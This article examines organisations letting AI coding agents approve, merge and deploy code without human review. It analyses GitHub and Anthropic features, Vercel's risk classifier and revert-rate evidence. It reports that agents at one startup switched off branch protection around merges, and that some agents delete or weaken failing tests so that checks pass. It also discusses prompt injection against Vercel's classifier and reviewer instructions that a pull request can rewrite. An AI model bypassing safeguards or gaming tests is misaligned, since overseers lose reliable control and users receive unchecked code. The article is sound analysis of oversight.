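# Letting AI agents merge code, deploy it and change production systems without human review

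## What is handed over when an AI agent may merge, deploy or change production?

AI coding agents are language models that carry out programming tasks in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a code repository or a database. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Copilot, from the code-hosting platform GitHub, are two well-known examples. Agents read existing code, edit it, run tests and propose the result. Traditionally, a person then reads the proposal, accepts it and decides when it reaches users. Some organisations now let agents make these later decisions too, and some give agents credentials to change *production*, the live system and its data rather than test copies. Each of these permissions removes human supervision from one part of the work.

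### The path of one change

Suppose a developer asks Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's side rather than on the developer's machine, to fix a web shop's invoices that show the wrong delivery date. The agent creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code unchanged, and makes its edits there. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the Copilot agents, the agent can by default push only to that branch, not directly to the default branch. It also cannot read the repository's secrets (stored passwords and keys) unless someone has added them to its environment. Some tools involve a person even earlier. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

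When the edit is ready, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that GitHub holds for checks and review. Automated tests normally start at once, but GitHub treats this agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so a person must click a button before the workflows (scripts that run the tests and other jobs) can start. Those workflows may have access to secrets, which the new code could misuse. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that administrators can now remove this approval step to get test results faster.

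Branch protection is a group of repository settings that block a merge until stated conditions are met. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the two conditions that matter most here. A required check is an automated test run that must pass, and a required approval normally comes from an account other than the author's. A team can require several approvals, or one from the designated owner of the affected files, and can have an approval lapse if the code changes afterwards. When the agent opens the pull request, the person who requested the change cannot approve it, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. So a second developer at the web shop has to read the invoice fix, and can reject it.

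Merging adds the change to the shared code. A person can click the merge button or turn on auto-merge in advance, which merges the change as soon as the required reviews and checks have passed. Until then, the author or anyone with write permission can turn auto-merge off, according to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*. Deployment is the last step and puts the merged code into the live system. GitHub lets a team name up to six people or groups as reviewers for an environment such as production. One of them must approve before the deployment job runs, and the team can bar whoever started the deployment from approving it. After deployment, customers see the new invoices, and a person can only reverse the change.

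All of these stops depend on settings. In a repository without branch protection, anyone with write access can merge the invoice fix as soon as it exists.

### Five permissions, and how they combine

An organisation can hand an agent five different things along this path.

- Permission to approve: the agent's review counts as a required approval. GitHub has offered this for its Copilot reviewer since September 2026, switched off by default, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced.
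- Permission to merge: the agent adds a change to the shared code once the conditions hold. Claude Code has an option of this kind, which Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes: it attempts the merge after all checks pass.
- Permission to deploy: the agent starts the release of merged code, or gives the approval for which a release is waiting.
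- Production write access: the agent holds credentials that can change or delete live data or infrastructure. This one avoids the path altogether. An agent with the database password can rewrite the delivery dates in the shop's live records with no pull request, test or reviewer in between.
- Permission to alter the settings that enforce the other limits. GitHub gives it to repository administrators and to roles that carry the right to edit rules.

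Permission to approve code or to merge it gives an agent fairly little power on its own, because a person still has to do the other step. An agent with both permissions can add code to the shared codebase without a person approving or merging it.

Whether a merge changes production depends on the team's release process. The blog post *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment* (2010), by a co-author of the book *Continuous Delivery*, defines continuous deployment as releasing every good build to users. Continuous delivery only keeps the software ready for release, and the business decides when to release it. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, the only difference between the two is a manual approval. If a team has removed that approval, an agent with permission to merge can also deploy. The effect of a merge can also depend on the branch. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*,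 describes twelve weeks of agent-driven work at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is technical lead. A push to the branch called production deployed automatically, while a merge into the main branch did not. Of 786 merged pull requests, five were releases into production. An agent with the right to merge into main could make extensive changes to the shared code and still need somebody to release them.

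A merge may also change the servers and networks an application runs on. Many teams keep files describing this infrastructure beside the code, and *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studies pull requests from agents that change both at once. If the release system applies those files automatically, an agent can reconfigure production without having a production password.

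An agent that approves deployments also decides which code can read the environment's secrets, because GitHub lets a deployment job read any secret stored there once the job is approved. GitHub also warns that removing the early stop before the tests may let unreviewed code from Copilot gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

Anyone who can change the settings has most of the other rights too, because they can lift a rule, act, and restore it. By default, branch protection does not apply to administrators. In 2025 GitHub also added an exemption for trusted automation, which "silently skips enforcement", according to its *New ruleset bypass type* (2025). An ordinary bypass, by contrast, requires a deliberate act and leaves prominent traces for auditors. At Bashi AI the agents worked through the technical lead's own account, which could open, review and merge pull requests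 and administer branch protection. Agents switched enforcement off around individual merges.

### Where the person stands

Each of these permissions can come with one of four levels of human oversight. A person may have to approve an action before it happens, may be able to stop an action that would otherwise go ahead, or may review a sample of actions afterwards, when mistakes can be corrected but not prevented. The fourth level is no human oversight.

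Published scales of autonomy draw these lines differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that builds, defends and tests software, puts the live veto and the later sample on one level, for reversible actions with limited consequences. On the level above, people learn of an action afterwards or not at all. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, calls its highest level "unattended delivery", where a person writes the policy and reviews the audit, and the agent merges and deploys within that policy. The veto and the sample are worth separating here because only the veto can stop the wrong invoices from going out.

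*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The paper's definition of a user includes other AI systems as well as people, so a company could truthfully report that every change had an approver even if no person approved any of them.

The value of being able to intervene depends on whether anyone is watching. Anthropic's study found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to monitoring and intervening when it matters. That seems a fair reading of interactive sessions, where the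 user has the work on screen, but it applies less well to a merge in the middle of the night. At the software company Intercom, a merged change reaches production in 12 minutes, so if nobody is awake to veto it, people can at best review it afterwards.

### AI authorship is not absence of review

A human may still check code that an AI wrote. More than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, which tells developers that they have probably approved an agent's pull request without noticing. The figure shows how common agents have become, but not how many of those changes a human also read.

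Studies have often found that agents' pull requests are reviewed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests from the first half of 2025 in five repositories that had many of both. An account other than the author's had reviewed or commented on 89 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 95 per cent of the people's. Only 41 per cent of the agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 80 per cent of the people's, but part of that gap came from people who merged their own work without approval.

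The 89 per cent is not a count of human readers, though. In one case, the comment came from a collaborator's account two minutes after the pull request opened, and began with a statement that a crew of AI agents had done the review. It would also be a mistake to assume that an AI review rules out a human one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, study changes that AI both wrote and reviewed, and caution that people may have reviewed the same changes outside their data. A change counts as unreviewed by a person only if it went ahead with no recorded human review, regardless of who wrote it or whether an AI reviewed it.

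Merges raise a similar difficulty, because the log records which account executed a merge but not who decided to merge. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving AI tools, nearly all from the spring and summer of 2025. An automated account executed the merge in only 54. In 33 of those, a person had already completed a review, so the bot only carried out the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, which might mean that an agent decided to merge or that a person had set up auto-merge beforehand.

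Those 54 cases also show only where agents used their permission to merge, so they are weak evidence of how many agents have it. Chung and Hassan give three possible reasons why agents so rarely merge: the technical means could be missing, the tools might not offer the option by default, or the organisation might decline to switch it on. They think the means already existed in 2025. GitHub and Anthropic have since added merging by agents to their products, which changes the second reason, but each organisation still decides whether to allow it.

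### What the permission records

The permissions are a useful marker because a grant of merge rights shows what an organisation was prepared to let a model do to its own product, whereas a capability test measures what the model can do under test conditions. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability, so a strong agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a weak one left alone with a simple task may have a lot. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, apply this idea by scoring autonomy from the code that runs an agent. They assess the agent's possible impact and the oversight on it without giving it a task.

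In practice, the autonomy users give an agent can differ from what it is capable of. Anthropic found in early 2026 that even the longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code lasted only around 42 minutes. The evaluation group METR had estimated that one of the models then in use could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Anthropic notes that the comparison is loose, because the first figure measures the model's running time and the second a human's working time. It still concluded that users gave the models less autonomy than the models could handle.

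*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more authority. Reliability came first, in 66 per cent of the answers, but 59 per cent asked for at least one of three other things: limits on what the agent may touch, a view of what it is doing, or a way to undo it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time, based on its record with each kind of action, and permanently keeping human approval for some kinds however good the record. The authority a firm grants therefore reflects its confidence in its rollback tools and logs as well as in the model, and two firms running the same model could sensibly grant different permissions. A firm may also grant authority because its reviewers could not keep up with the queue.

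The grant of permission has other faults as a marker. Some grants are narrow. An administrator can confine Copilot's approvals to chosen file paths, such as the documentation alone. The documentation company Mintlify asks customers who want automatic merging to let its app bypass the review and check requirements on the branch they publish from, but this matters little if the repository holds only help pages. Other grants are accidental, as when a developer with administrator rights starts an agent under their own login and the agent inherits the exemption from branch protection. Others are never used. A list of permissions can also miss access that agents have in practice. No agent at Bashi AI had its own GitHub account, so an inspector checking the company's accounts would have found only people and a dependency bot.

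### Dependency updates, the older practice

Teams were merging some code without human review before language-model agents existed. Most programs rely on dependencies, which are libraries that other people maintain, and bots open pull requests to update a library when a new version is released. Teams that trust their tests let these updates merge automatically. The blogger thehale, in *How to automatically merge trusted Pull Requests on GitHub*, recommends automatic merging for trusted people and bots, but notes that GitHub's defaults block it to keep malicious code out. The mechanism is auto-merge, which GitHub opened to all users in *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021). Someone with permission to merge switches it on for a pull request, and GitHub waits for the missing approvals and checks before merging. Manji treated the 63 pull requests from a dependency bot separately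 when testing whether Bashi AI's approval rule had held.

Automatically merging a bot's library updates was never free of risk, since a new version can contain anything. But the bot's own edit has a predictable form, a person chose the merge rule in advance, and the bot cannot change the tests that check its edit. An agent may change any file in the repository, including the tests. GitHub's guide for reviewers warns that some agents, faced with a failing check, delete the test, skip the step or alter the command so that it can no longer fail. Auto-merge only waits for the conditions for merging to be met, while Agent Merge, a newer feature of the Copilot app, has an agent work to meet them. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent reads the pull request, repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts with other changes, deals with reviewers' comments, and merges as soon as the platform allows.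 Until September 2026, the required approval was the only one of these conditions that Copilot could not meet itself.

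## How can an AI's approval replace a person's?

Since September 2026, an approval from GitHub's Copilot can count toward the approvals a repository requires before a merge. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't affect merging by itself, but if administrators have enabled approvals, Copilot can also submit an approving review, which GitHub counts like a teammate's.

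The feature is in public preview and is off by default. An enterprise is a company account that can hold many organisations, and its administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation choose. An organisation's administrators can turn approvals on or off for all repositories, enable them for selected ones, or let repository administrators decide. A repository's administrators can also limit approvals by file path, so the web shop with the faulty invoices could accept Copilot's approval for its help pages and still require a colleague's for the invoice code.

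If someone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval. This stops an author from getting a harmless version approved and then adding something else. Copilot reviews the new version only if the repository has automatic reviews of new pushes turned on or somebody requests another review.

Two aspects of how Copilot reviews code matter more now that its approval can count. First, it takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets whoever writes a change, including an AI agent, rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. Second, Copilot skips certain files, including the lists of a program's dependencies, where an attacker could add a malicious library. Its overview comment names the skipped files, according to GitHub's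 *Copilot code review* (2026), but this helps only if a person reads the comment. A team can require human approval for changes to sensitive paths by using the rule that GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes. For example, it could require two approvals from a security team for any change to authentication files. In its documentation of Copilot's approvals, GitHub still advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

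### From comments to approvals

GitHub faced a simpler form of this problem before it had an AI reviewer. GitHub Actions, its service for running automated workflows, could approve pull requests, so developers could use a workflow to approve their own changes. In January 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, to protect against "merging a change that was not reviewed by another user". It left workflow approvals on by default because turning them off would have broken existing workflows, so each organisation's administrators had to turn them off themselves. Copilot's approvals are off by default.

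For its first years, Copilot's reviewer could only comment. GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* explained in 2025 that Copilot's reviews therefore did not count toward required approvals, and this was still the rule in July 2026. Shortly before letting Copilot approve pull requests, GitHub extended Copilot's full reviews to those written by its own coding agent and removed a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines. The announcement of approvals makes no exception for changes the agent wrote. In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot could then both write a change and approve it. The developer who requested the change could merge it, but their own approval would not count.

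Anthropic also went from ruling out AI approval to allowing it within a year. In March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* ruled out approvals by its AI reviewer, calling approval "still a human call". In November, *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a beta in which Claude can approve routine changes if a team's policy allows it. The team writes the policy as a file in the repository. Its rules set how many people must approve changes to given paths and where Claude may approve them. The rules can depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's judgement of risk.

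The product reads its policy from the default branch, so an author cannot use a pull request to loosen the rules that govern it. But once an organisation has met the setup requirements, anyone who can merge a policy file into that branch can turn the feature on, whereas GitHub leaves this to administrators. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that the company recommends most customers first run the feature in an observe-only mode.

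Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists several ways a change can merge without anyone but its author looking at it. The author can count as one of the required human approvers, so if the policy requires only one, no second person has to be involved. If the policy requires none, a bot's change can merge without any person seeing it. A rule that lets Claude approve changes does not start a code review, so unless the team requires a successful review, Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor an AI has checked for faults.

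### Vercel's risk classifier

The cloud-hosting company Vercel built its own approval system before either product existed. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the system works in one large repository, which holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week. Every one used to need a person's approval, and the average wait from "ready for review" to merge was 29 hours.

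Vercel uses Google's Gemini, a language model, to label each pull request as high or low risk. The model receives the title, the description and the diff (the lines added and removed). Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are high risk. Changes to the user interface, styling, tests and documentation are low risk, as are refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour) and features that are still switched off. Treating test changes as low risk is questionable, because some agents weaken tests so that their code passes.

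The model must return four fields in a fixed order:

- evidence, as exact quotations from the diff
- a rationale
- a list of the changes, by file
- the risk level

In Vercel's example, the evidence is a line that sets a text colour, the rationale is that only the theme's styling changes, and the level is low. A language model generates its output in sequence, so this order makes it quote the evidence and explain its reasoning before it chooses a level. If it finds no evidence of risk in the code, it chooses low. Phamous and colleagues say they tuned the classifier to err towards high, because an unnecessary review does less harm than risky code that nobody reviews. These two policies can conflict, because a small edit to a function can break payment code elsewhere that relies on it, and the diff may contain no sign of this.

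Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always high risk, and a person must always review changes to paths protected by the repository's CODEOWNERS file, which lists who is responsible for which files.

Vercel's classifier sorts changes by risk, and Phamous and colleagues describe no step in which it looks for bugs. A low-risk label therefore lets a change skip review, whereas Copilot approves a change after checking it for faults.

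According to Vercel, the classifier labels 92 per cent of security changes and 93 per cent of data-integrity changes as high risk, against 0.2 per cent of styling changes and 0.4 per cent of documentation changes. Of 100 security changes, it would label about eight as low risk, though chance would usually vary the number between three and thirteen. Those changes could merge without human review unless a fixed rule caught them or Vercel did not trust their author. Vercel's promise that high-risk changes always get human review therefore covers only the changes that the classifier labels as high risk. Vercel's staff measured accuracy against their own assessment of risk, and they do not say how many security changes the 92 per cent is based on.

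### Rollout and defences

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the label appeared only as an informational check while the team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt. In the second, Vercel's agent posted the label and its reasons on every pull request, and engineers could report mistakes through a link marked "Incorrect?". Staff reviewed these reports and added confirmed errors to the classifier's test set. In the third, the agent approved low-risk changes, and its approval satisfied branch protection. High-risk changes received a warning comment and still needed a person's approval. Engineers could ask for a review of any change.

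The team decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1 per cent, three times the baseline of 1.7 per cent, if rollbacks of the live site exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team's mood turned against it. Setting limits in advance is good practice, but these were generous. The first would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671 changes that skipped review. The rollback limit is also hard to match with the results, because 7.2 is three times 2.4, while Phamous and colleagues report 2.8 rollbacks a week before the change.

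The classifier reads text that the author of a pull request controls, so an attacker can hide instructions to the model in it (prompt injection). To limit what such an attack could do, Vercel gives the model no tools, and the model's answer can lead only to an approval or a warning comment. If the model fails or returns something invalid, the change goes to a person. The system strips invisible characters from the input before passing it to the model, because they can carry instructions that a human reader would miss. It also removes images and insecure links from the model's text before posting it. First-time contributors and placeholder accounts never get automatic approval. On every deployment, the classifier must pass Vercel's tests for three kinds of injection.

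Phamous and colleagues accept that no defence is complete and cite Carlini and colleagues, who in 2025 got past twelve published defences at success rates of 71 to 100 per cent. Phamous and colleagues say the worst case is that one low-risk pull request gets automatic approval. This understates the danger, because a successful attack would cause a higher-risk change to be labelled low risk. The file limit, the protected paths and the ban on untrusted authors are more dependable because they do not rely on the model's judgement.

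It is unclear whether the agent or a person performs the merge. Phamous and colleagues write at the start that an agent "reviews and merges" most pull requests, and their chart captions refer to auto-merged changes. In their technical account, however, the agent only approves or warns. They report that merges have shifted from the afternoon to between 6 and 10 in the evening because engineers now merge when they finish work, which suggests that people still start the merges. If so, the agent has permission to approve changes but not to merge them, and the engineer who wrote a change can merge it without a second person.

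### What 671 unreviewed changes can show

During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and Vercel reverted none of them. It reverted two (0.39 per cent) of the 513 low-risk changes that were reviewed. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

They give 0.6 per cent as the upper bound on the revert rate for unreviewed changes. It comes from the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a range for a true rate from a sample. The method keeps every rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, which gives 95 per cent confidence. With an observed rate of zero in *n* changes, the condition is

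*p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≤ 3.84/(*n* + 3.84),

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. For 671 changes this is 3.84/674.84, or 0.57 per cent. A true rate of one revert in about 175 changes would therefore still be consistent with the result.

That bound is higher than the 0.39 per cent in the reviewed group, so it does not rule out a higher revert rate for unreviewed changes. A direct comparison of the groups is also inconclusive. If review made no difference and the two reverts fell at random among all 1,184 changes, the chance that both landed in the reviewed group would be (513/1,184) × (512/1,183), or about 19 per cent. If skipping review doubled the revert rate, the chance would still be about 8 per cent. To detect a doubling from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent reliably (with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level), Vercel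 would need roughly 5,800 changes in each group, which would take more than six months at 400 pull requests a week.

More data of this kind would not remove the selection bias, because Vercel did not choose at random which changes got a review. The 513 reviewed changes are 43 per cent of the low-risk total, the same share that Phamous and colleagues give for voluntary reviews, so their control group seems to consist of changes that someone chose to have reviewed. Engineers probably ask for a review more often when they are unsure, which would make the reviewed changes riskier from the start and could hide a benefit of review. The comparison with the repository's general revert rate of 1.7 per cent has a similar flaw, since that rate includes high-risk changes. Phamous and colleagues also do not say how long they waited for reverts after each merge.

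So Vercel has good evidence that skipping review did not cause a large number of reverts among changes that its classifier rated safe and whose authors were willing to go without a reviewer.

The gains in speed are much larger. Average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9. The number of pull requests per active author rose from 2.6 to 3.8 a week, while each reviewer's load dropped from 13 to just over 5. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers also raised security concerns on 27.2 per cent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 per cent, perhaps because they had more time or because they knew from the warning comment what to look for. These figures only compare before and after, so other changes at Vercel could have contributed, but removing a required step probably shortened the wait.

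### The headline figure

The published counts do not match the 58 per cent in the post's title. The 671 unreviewed changes are 57 per cent of the 1,184 low-risk ones. Phamous and colleagues also mention 261 high-risk changes in one stage of the experiment. Adding these brings the total to 1,445, of which 46 per cent skipped review. If 671 were 58 per cent of all pull requests, the total would be about 1,157, which is fewer than the low-risk changes alone.

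The figures may cover different periods, since the 58 per cent is from April 2026, when the post appeared, and the counts are from the experiment. If 18 per cent of pull requests are high risk, as in the combined counts, about 71 per cent of the low-risk ones would have to skip review to reach 58 per cent overall. That share was 61 per cent in the first week of automatic approval and averaged 57 per cent over the whole experiment, so there is no sign that it rose after the first week. The 58 per cent may instead be a share of low-risk changes only. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI alone approved 19.2 per cent of the company's pull requests, well below even the lower estimate of 46 per cent.

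### Was mandatory review already hollow?

Phamous and colleagues also argue that mandatory review at Vercel was "already theater", because 52 per cent of approvals came without a comment and reviewers approved 18 per cent of pull requests in under five minutes. If most reviews caught nothing, the company lost little by no longer requiring them. It may also have better records, because every change now comes with a written risk assessment. Vercel reports that it stayed compliant with SOC 2, a common security audit standard. The one rollback linked to an incident also supports their case, because the classifier had labelled that change, to the site's redirects, as high risk and a human reviewer approved it anyway.

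Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) argue in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that, at Anthropic, asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it.

But a silent approval can also mean that the reviewer read the change and found nothing wrong. Vercel's engineers seem to have valued such reviews, since they kept doing them by choice. After the requirement ended, 43 per cent of low-risk changes still got a review, and 70 per cent of those reviews contained no comment. Phamous and colleagues attribute these reviews to collaboration and sharing knowledge. Osmani and colleagues count shared understanding of the code as one of the two purposes of review, alongside finding faults, and a reviewer can gain that understanding without writing anything.

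Review can also improve a change before anybody reads it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers hold their work to higher standards when they know peers will examine it. Comment counts cannot capture this effect. A short experiment may also fail to show what happens when the effect is lost, because Vercel's engineers had until recently expected someone to read every change, and their careful habits could fade slowly. Even so, Adams and colleagues' system merges low-risk changes automatically, without a human reviewer.

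The strongest argument against Vercel's approach is that a second person should consent to a change, which was GitHub's reason for the 2022 setting. If an attacker takes over a trusted engineer's account, or an agent working through that account goes wrong, a required human approval means somebody else must act before the code can merge. Even a hurried reviewer might ask why a colleague is submitting odd changes at midnight. This protection matters only in rare cases, so a few weeks without reverts are weak evidence about its value. Vercel still requires human approval for the paths in its CODEOWNERS file and for changes the classifier labels high risk. Against a malicious change written to look harmless, the company's safety depends mostly on whether that file lists the right paths.

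## Do changes that no person reviewed fail more often?

Nobody has published a comparison that shows whether unreviewed changes fail more often. Several companies, including Vercel with its 671 changes, report few failures among changes merged without human review, but each company skipped review for the changes it expected to be safe. The software company Honeycomb reports a steep rise in incidents, but it kept human review throughout.

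### Intercom's revert rates

Intercom's review agent assigns each part of a review to a separate sub-agent. One judges whether the description explains the problem, and another judges whether the code does what the description says. Others look for safety problems, logical errors and departures from the company's practices. The agent also checks how a change affects code that the change does not edit. In a test on old pull requests, it objected to a one-line edit of on-screen text. Staff thought the objection was a mistake until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the codebase.

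The agent refuses to approve large changes and tells authors to break them up. Any engineer can still ask for a human reviewer, and whoever ships a change has to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. By April 2026, agents drove over 93 per cent of the pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases, and only an AI had approved about 19 per cent of pull requests.

Intercom started with a pilot of over 100 pull requests and reverted none of those the AI approved. Zero reverts in 100 changes is consistent with a true revert rate of up to 3.7 per cent, by the Wilson method used above for Vercel's results, so the pilot shows only that reverts were not common. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes were fully autonomous, meaning that Claude wrote the code and the AI system reviewed, approved and released it. Those changes bear most directly on the question, but Intercom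 gives no revert figure for them.

Intercom reverted 0.53 per cent of AI-written backend changes (code that runs on its servers) and 5.39 per cent of human-written ones. For the frontend, which users see, the rates were 0.22 and 2.00 per cent. Intercom describes the AI-written code as "reviewed and approved through our automated pipeline", but by its own figures this was true of only a minority. It reports that agents drove 93 per cent of pull requests and that AI alone approved 19 per cent. If both figures cover the same period and every merge needed an approval, people must have approved about four in five of the agents' changes. The 0.53 per cent is therefore mostly a revert rate for AI-written code that a person approved.

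The tenfold gap is hard to interpret even as a comparison of changes written by agents and by people. When agents write nearly all the changes, the few that people still write are probably the ones they would not trust to an agent. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* makes a similar point about approval. If the AI approves the easy changes, people are left with the hard ones, and the revert rate for changes that people approve rises even if they review as well as before.

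In public repositories, unlike at Intercom, agents' changes needed fixing more often than people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged change within 30 days. The later pull request had to have a "fix" label and edit at least one of the same files, and human annotators or a language model then judged whether it fixed the earlier change. In the first half of 2025, 3.68 per cent of agents' changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.34 per cent of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents have improved a great deal since then, and popular open-source projects differ from Intercom's codebase, so both results could be right. Neither result isolates the effect of removing the human reviewer.

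### How selection makes unreviewed changes look safe

Meta has by far the most data. When Adams and colleagues reported on its system, RADAR, it had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of its other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

But RADAR picks its changes partly by their predicted risk of causing an incident. A machine-learning model scores every change. In one example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10 per cent catches 60 per cent of the changes that cause incidents, which leaves 40 per cent among the other 90 per cent of changes. The flagged changes then have 0.6/0.1, or 6 times, the average incident rate, and the rest have 0.4/0.9, or 0.44 times. The flagged changes would therefore cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, even if both groups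 got the same review. RADAR's usual thresholds are much stricter, accepting only the safest half, fifth or twentieth of changes, depending on their source. Most changes must then also pass fixed rules and a review by a language model. Selection could therefore explain much of the fiftyfold gap, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

A policy change at Meta could have provided better evidence. The company raised one threshold for skipping human review from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent. If reviewers had been catching many faults in the newly admitted changes, failures should have risen once the reviews stopped. Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable, but they publish only overall rates, not rates from before and after the change. They add in a footnote that experts examined the incidents and, as the wording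 seems to mean, judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This judgement counts in RADAR's favour because hindsight usually makes faults look easier to spot, but the footnote does not give the number of incidents.

### More merges and more incidents at Honeycomb

At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, as its engineers handed more work to agents. Incidents also rose, from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second.

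Honeycomb concludes that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, and a rough calculation supports this. At the old incident rate per merge, 2.5 times as many merges would lead to about 46 incidents a quarter, and chance would usually put the count between 33 and 60. The actual count was just below that range in the first quarter and well inside it in the second.

Honeycomb does not let AI approve changes. Code from its "autobot", an agent that writes and commits code in unsupervised sessions, also goes through the normal review. The autobot produced 8.4 per cent of merges in June. Some reviews are demanding. Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes an AI-written optimisation that its author abandoned after a senior engineer criticised it over three rounds of review. The company's review bot had confidently reported a severe timing fault in the same change,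 but the engineer pointed out that the fault could not occur.

Honeycomb kept human review and still had nearly three times as many incidents, simply because it merged more changes. Its figures are therefore not evidence of what happens without review. A firm that drops review while its output is growing should count failures per change, or it may blame the lack of review for incidents caused by the extra volume.

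### What revert counts miss

Reverts are a poor measure of harm. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) leaves them out of its main outcomes because a revert can follow from a redesign or routine maintenance rather than a defect. Teams also repair many faults by merging a correction instead of reverting the original change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a verified fix within 30 days for 4.5 per cent of agents' merged changes, far above the revert rates that Intercom reports for AI-written code. Revert rates also depend on how readily a team reverts. People review all of Honeycomb's changes, yet it reverts one to three of about 70 on a typical day, or 1.4 to 4.3 per cent, possibly because its hourly releases make reverting easy.

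Some damage appears too slowly to show up in either measure. *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study cited by GitHub, found that agents' code adds more redundancy and technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) per change than people's code. Developers are unlikely to revert a change because it duplicates a function, but a year later someone may correct one copy and miss the other.

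AI reviewers may also miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code, and *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) collects evidence of this. When several models vote on a solution, they can agree on the same plausible wrong answer, and a single agent reviewing its own work tends to repeat its original errors. In one experiment with programs that check code, the errors in checks written by language models clustered much more tightly than human errors did. If the code, the review and the tests are all based on the same misreading of a requirement, the fault passes every check and may not be counted as a failure until a customer complains.

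The published results are probably better than typical, too. Vercel sells AI tools for developers and Intercom sells an AI product, and a company would have little reason to blog about an outage caused by its own unreviewed changes. Honeycomb did publish unflattering numbers, but it sells monitoring tools and so benefits from its advice to invest in monitoring.

### How closely do people review?

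The harm from skipping human review depends on how good that review would have been. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (ICSME 2024) examined pull requests from five large projects and found that 64.7 per cent had reviews with no comments. An "LGTM smell" is a superficial review (LGTM stands for "looks good to me"). A manual check found that superficial reviews were 3.5 times as common among pull requests without comments as among those with comments.

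Other counts are similar. Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*, based on the company's own data from 2023 onwards, found no comments on 46 per cent of merged pull requests and fewer than three words of review on another 19 per cent. Vercel's figure for approvals without comment was 52 per cent. When reviewers do comment, it is usually not about bugs. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes a 2015 Microsoft finding that only about 15 per cent of comments indicated a possible defect.

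It is harder to say whether silent reviews let more faults through. In the ICSME study, developers added commits more often after a silent approval, but how often the underlying issues were reopened did not differ significantly. Reviewers may comment most on the changes that worry them, which would hide any benefit of commenting.

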